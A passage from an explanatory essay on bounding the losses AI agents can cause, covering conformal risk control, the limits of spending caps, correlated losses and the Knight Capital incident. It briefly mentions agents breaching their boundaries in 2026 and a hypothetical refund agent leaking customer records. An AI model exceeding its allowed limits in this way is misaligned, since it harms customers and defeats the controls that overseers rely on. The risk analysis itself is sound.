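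The conditions can easily fail in practice. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may not be exchangeable, and a new model or refund policy would be enough to break this condition. Stricter settings can also increase losses. If the company sends employees so many requests that they start approving them without reading, more checking will cause more mistakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that in such cases the original method can produce an average loss close to the maximum.

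Two papers from 2026 deal with this second problem. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* bases a guarantee on stability, which roughly means that one extra case should hardly change the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* allows the average loss to exceed the target by an amount that grows with the number of settings the company compares and shrinks as it collects more cases. With 100 settings, 1,000 cases and a maximum loss of $500, the excess is on the order of $34 per request, ignoring a constant factor. The bound is valid but has little use for a company that wants to lose no more than $2.

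### Where caps fail

A cap limits only the kinds of harm it covers. The refund agent may stay within its spending limit and still email one customer's records to another, or promise refunds that a court makes the company pay. Knight had a limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders that caused the loss. *R-BED* lists unknown routes to harm as one of its limitations.

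Even when each loss has a small cap, the total can be large if the losses are correlated. Taleb warns insurers that many capped claims can add up to a loss almost as bad as an uncapped one. A single fault can also disable several caps at once, for example if the same server enforces the payment limit, the rate limit and the automatic stop.

Damage can continue after the agent stops. Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks while their prices moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones, but Knight's $460 million loss doesn't include their losses or gains. Stopping a system can also do harm. A company can pause refunds for an hour without much trouble, but a hospital that relies on an AI system to schedule urgent care needs a replacement ready before it switches the system off.

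A company can limit harms that have no natural price if it can count them, for example by capping the number of customer records an agent can open. If 1,000 agents each send 20 messages a minute for 30 minutes, they can mislead up to 600,000 people, whatever their spending limits. Such limits don't work for loss of dignity or trust. *R-BED* records these harms separately instead of converting them into money, which avoids false precision but leaves no single maximum to compare with a budget.

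Finally, the boundary may not hold, as the 2026 breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents showed. Suppose a company limits each failure to $1 million, but one failure in 10,000 exceeds the limit and costs $10 billion. Those rare breaches add $1 million to the average loss per failure, about as much as all the other failures would add if each one reached the limit.
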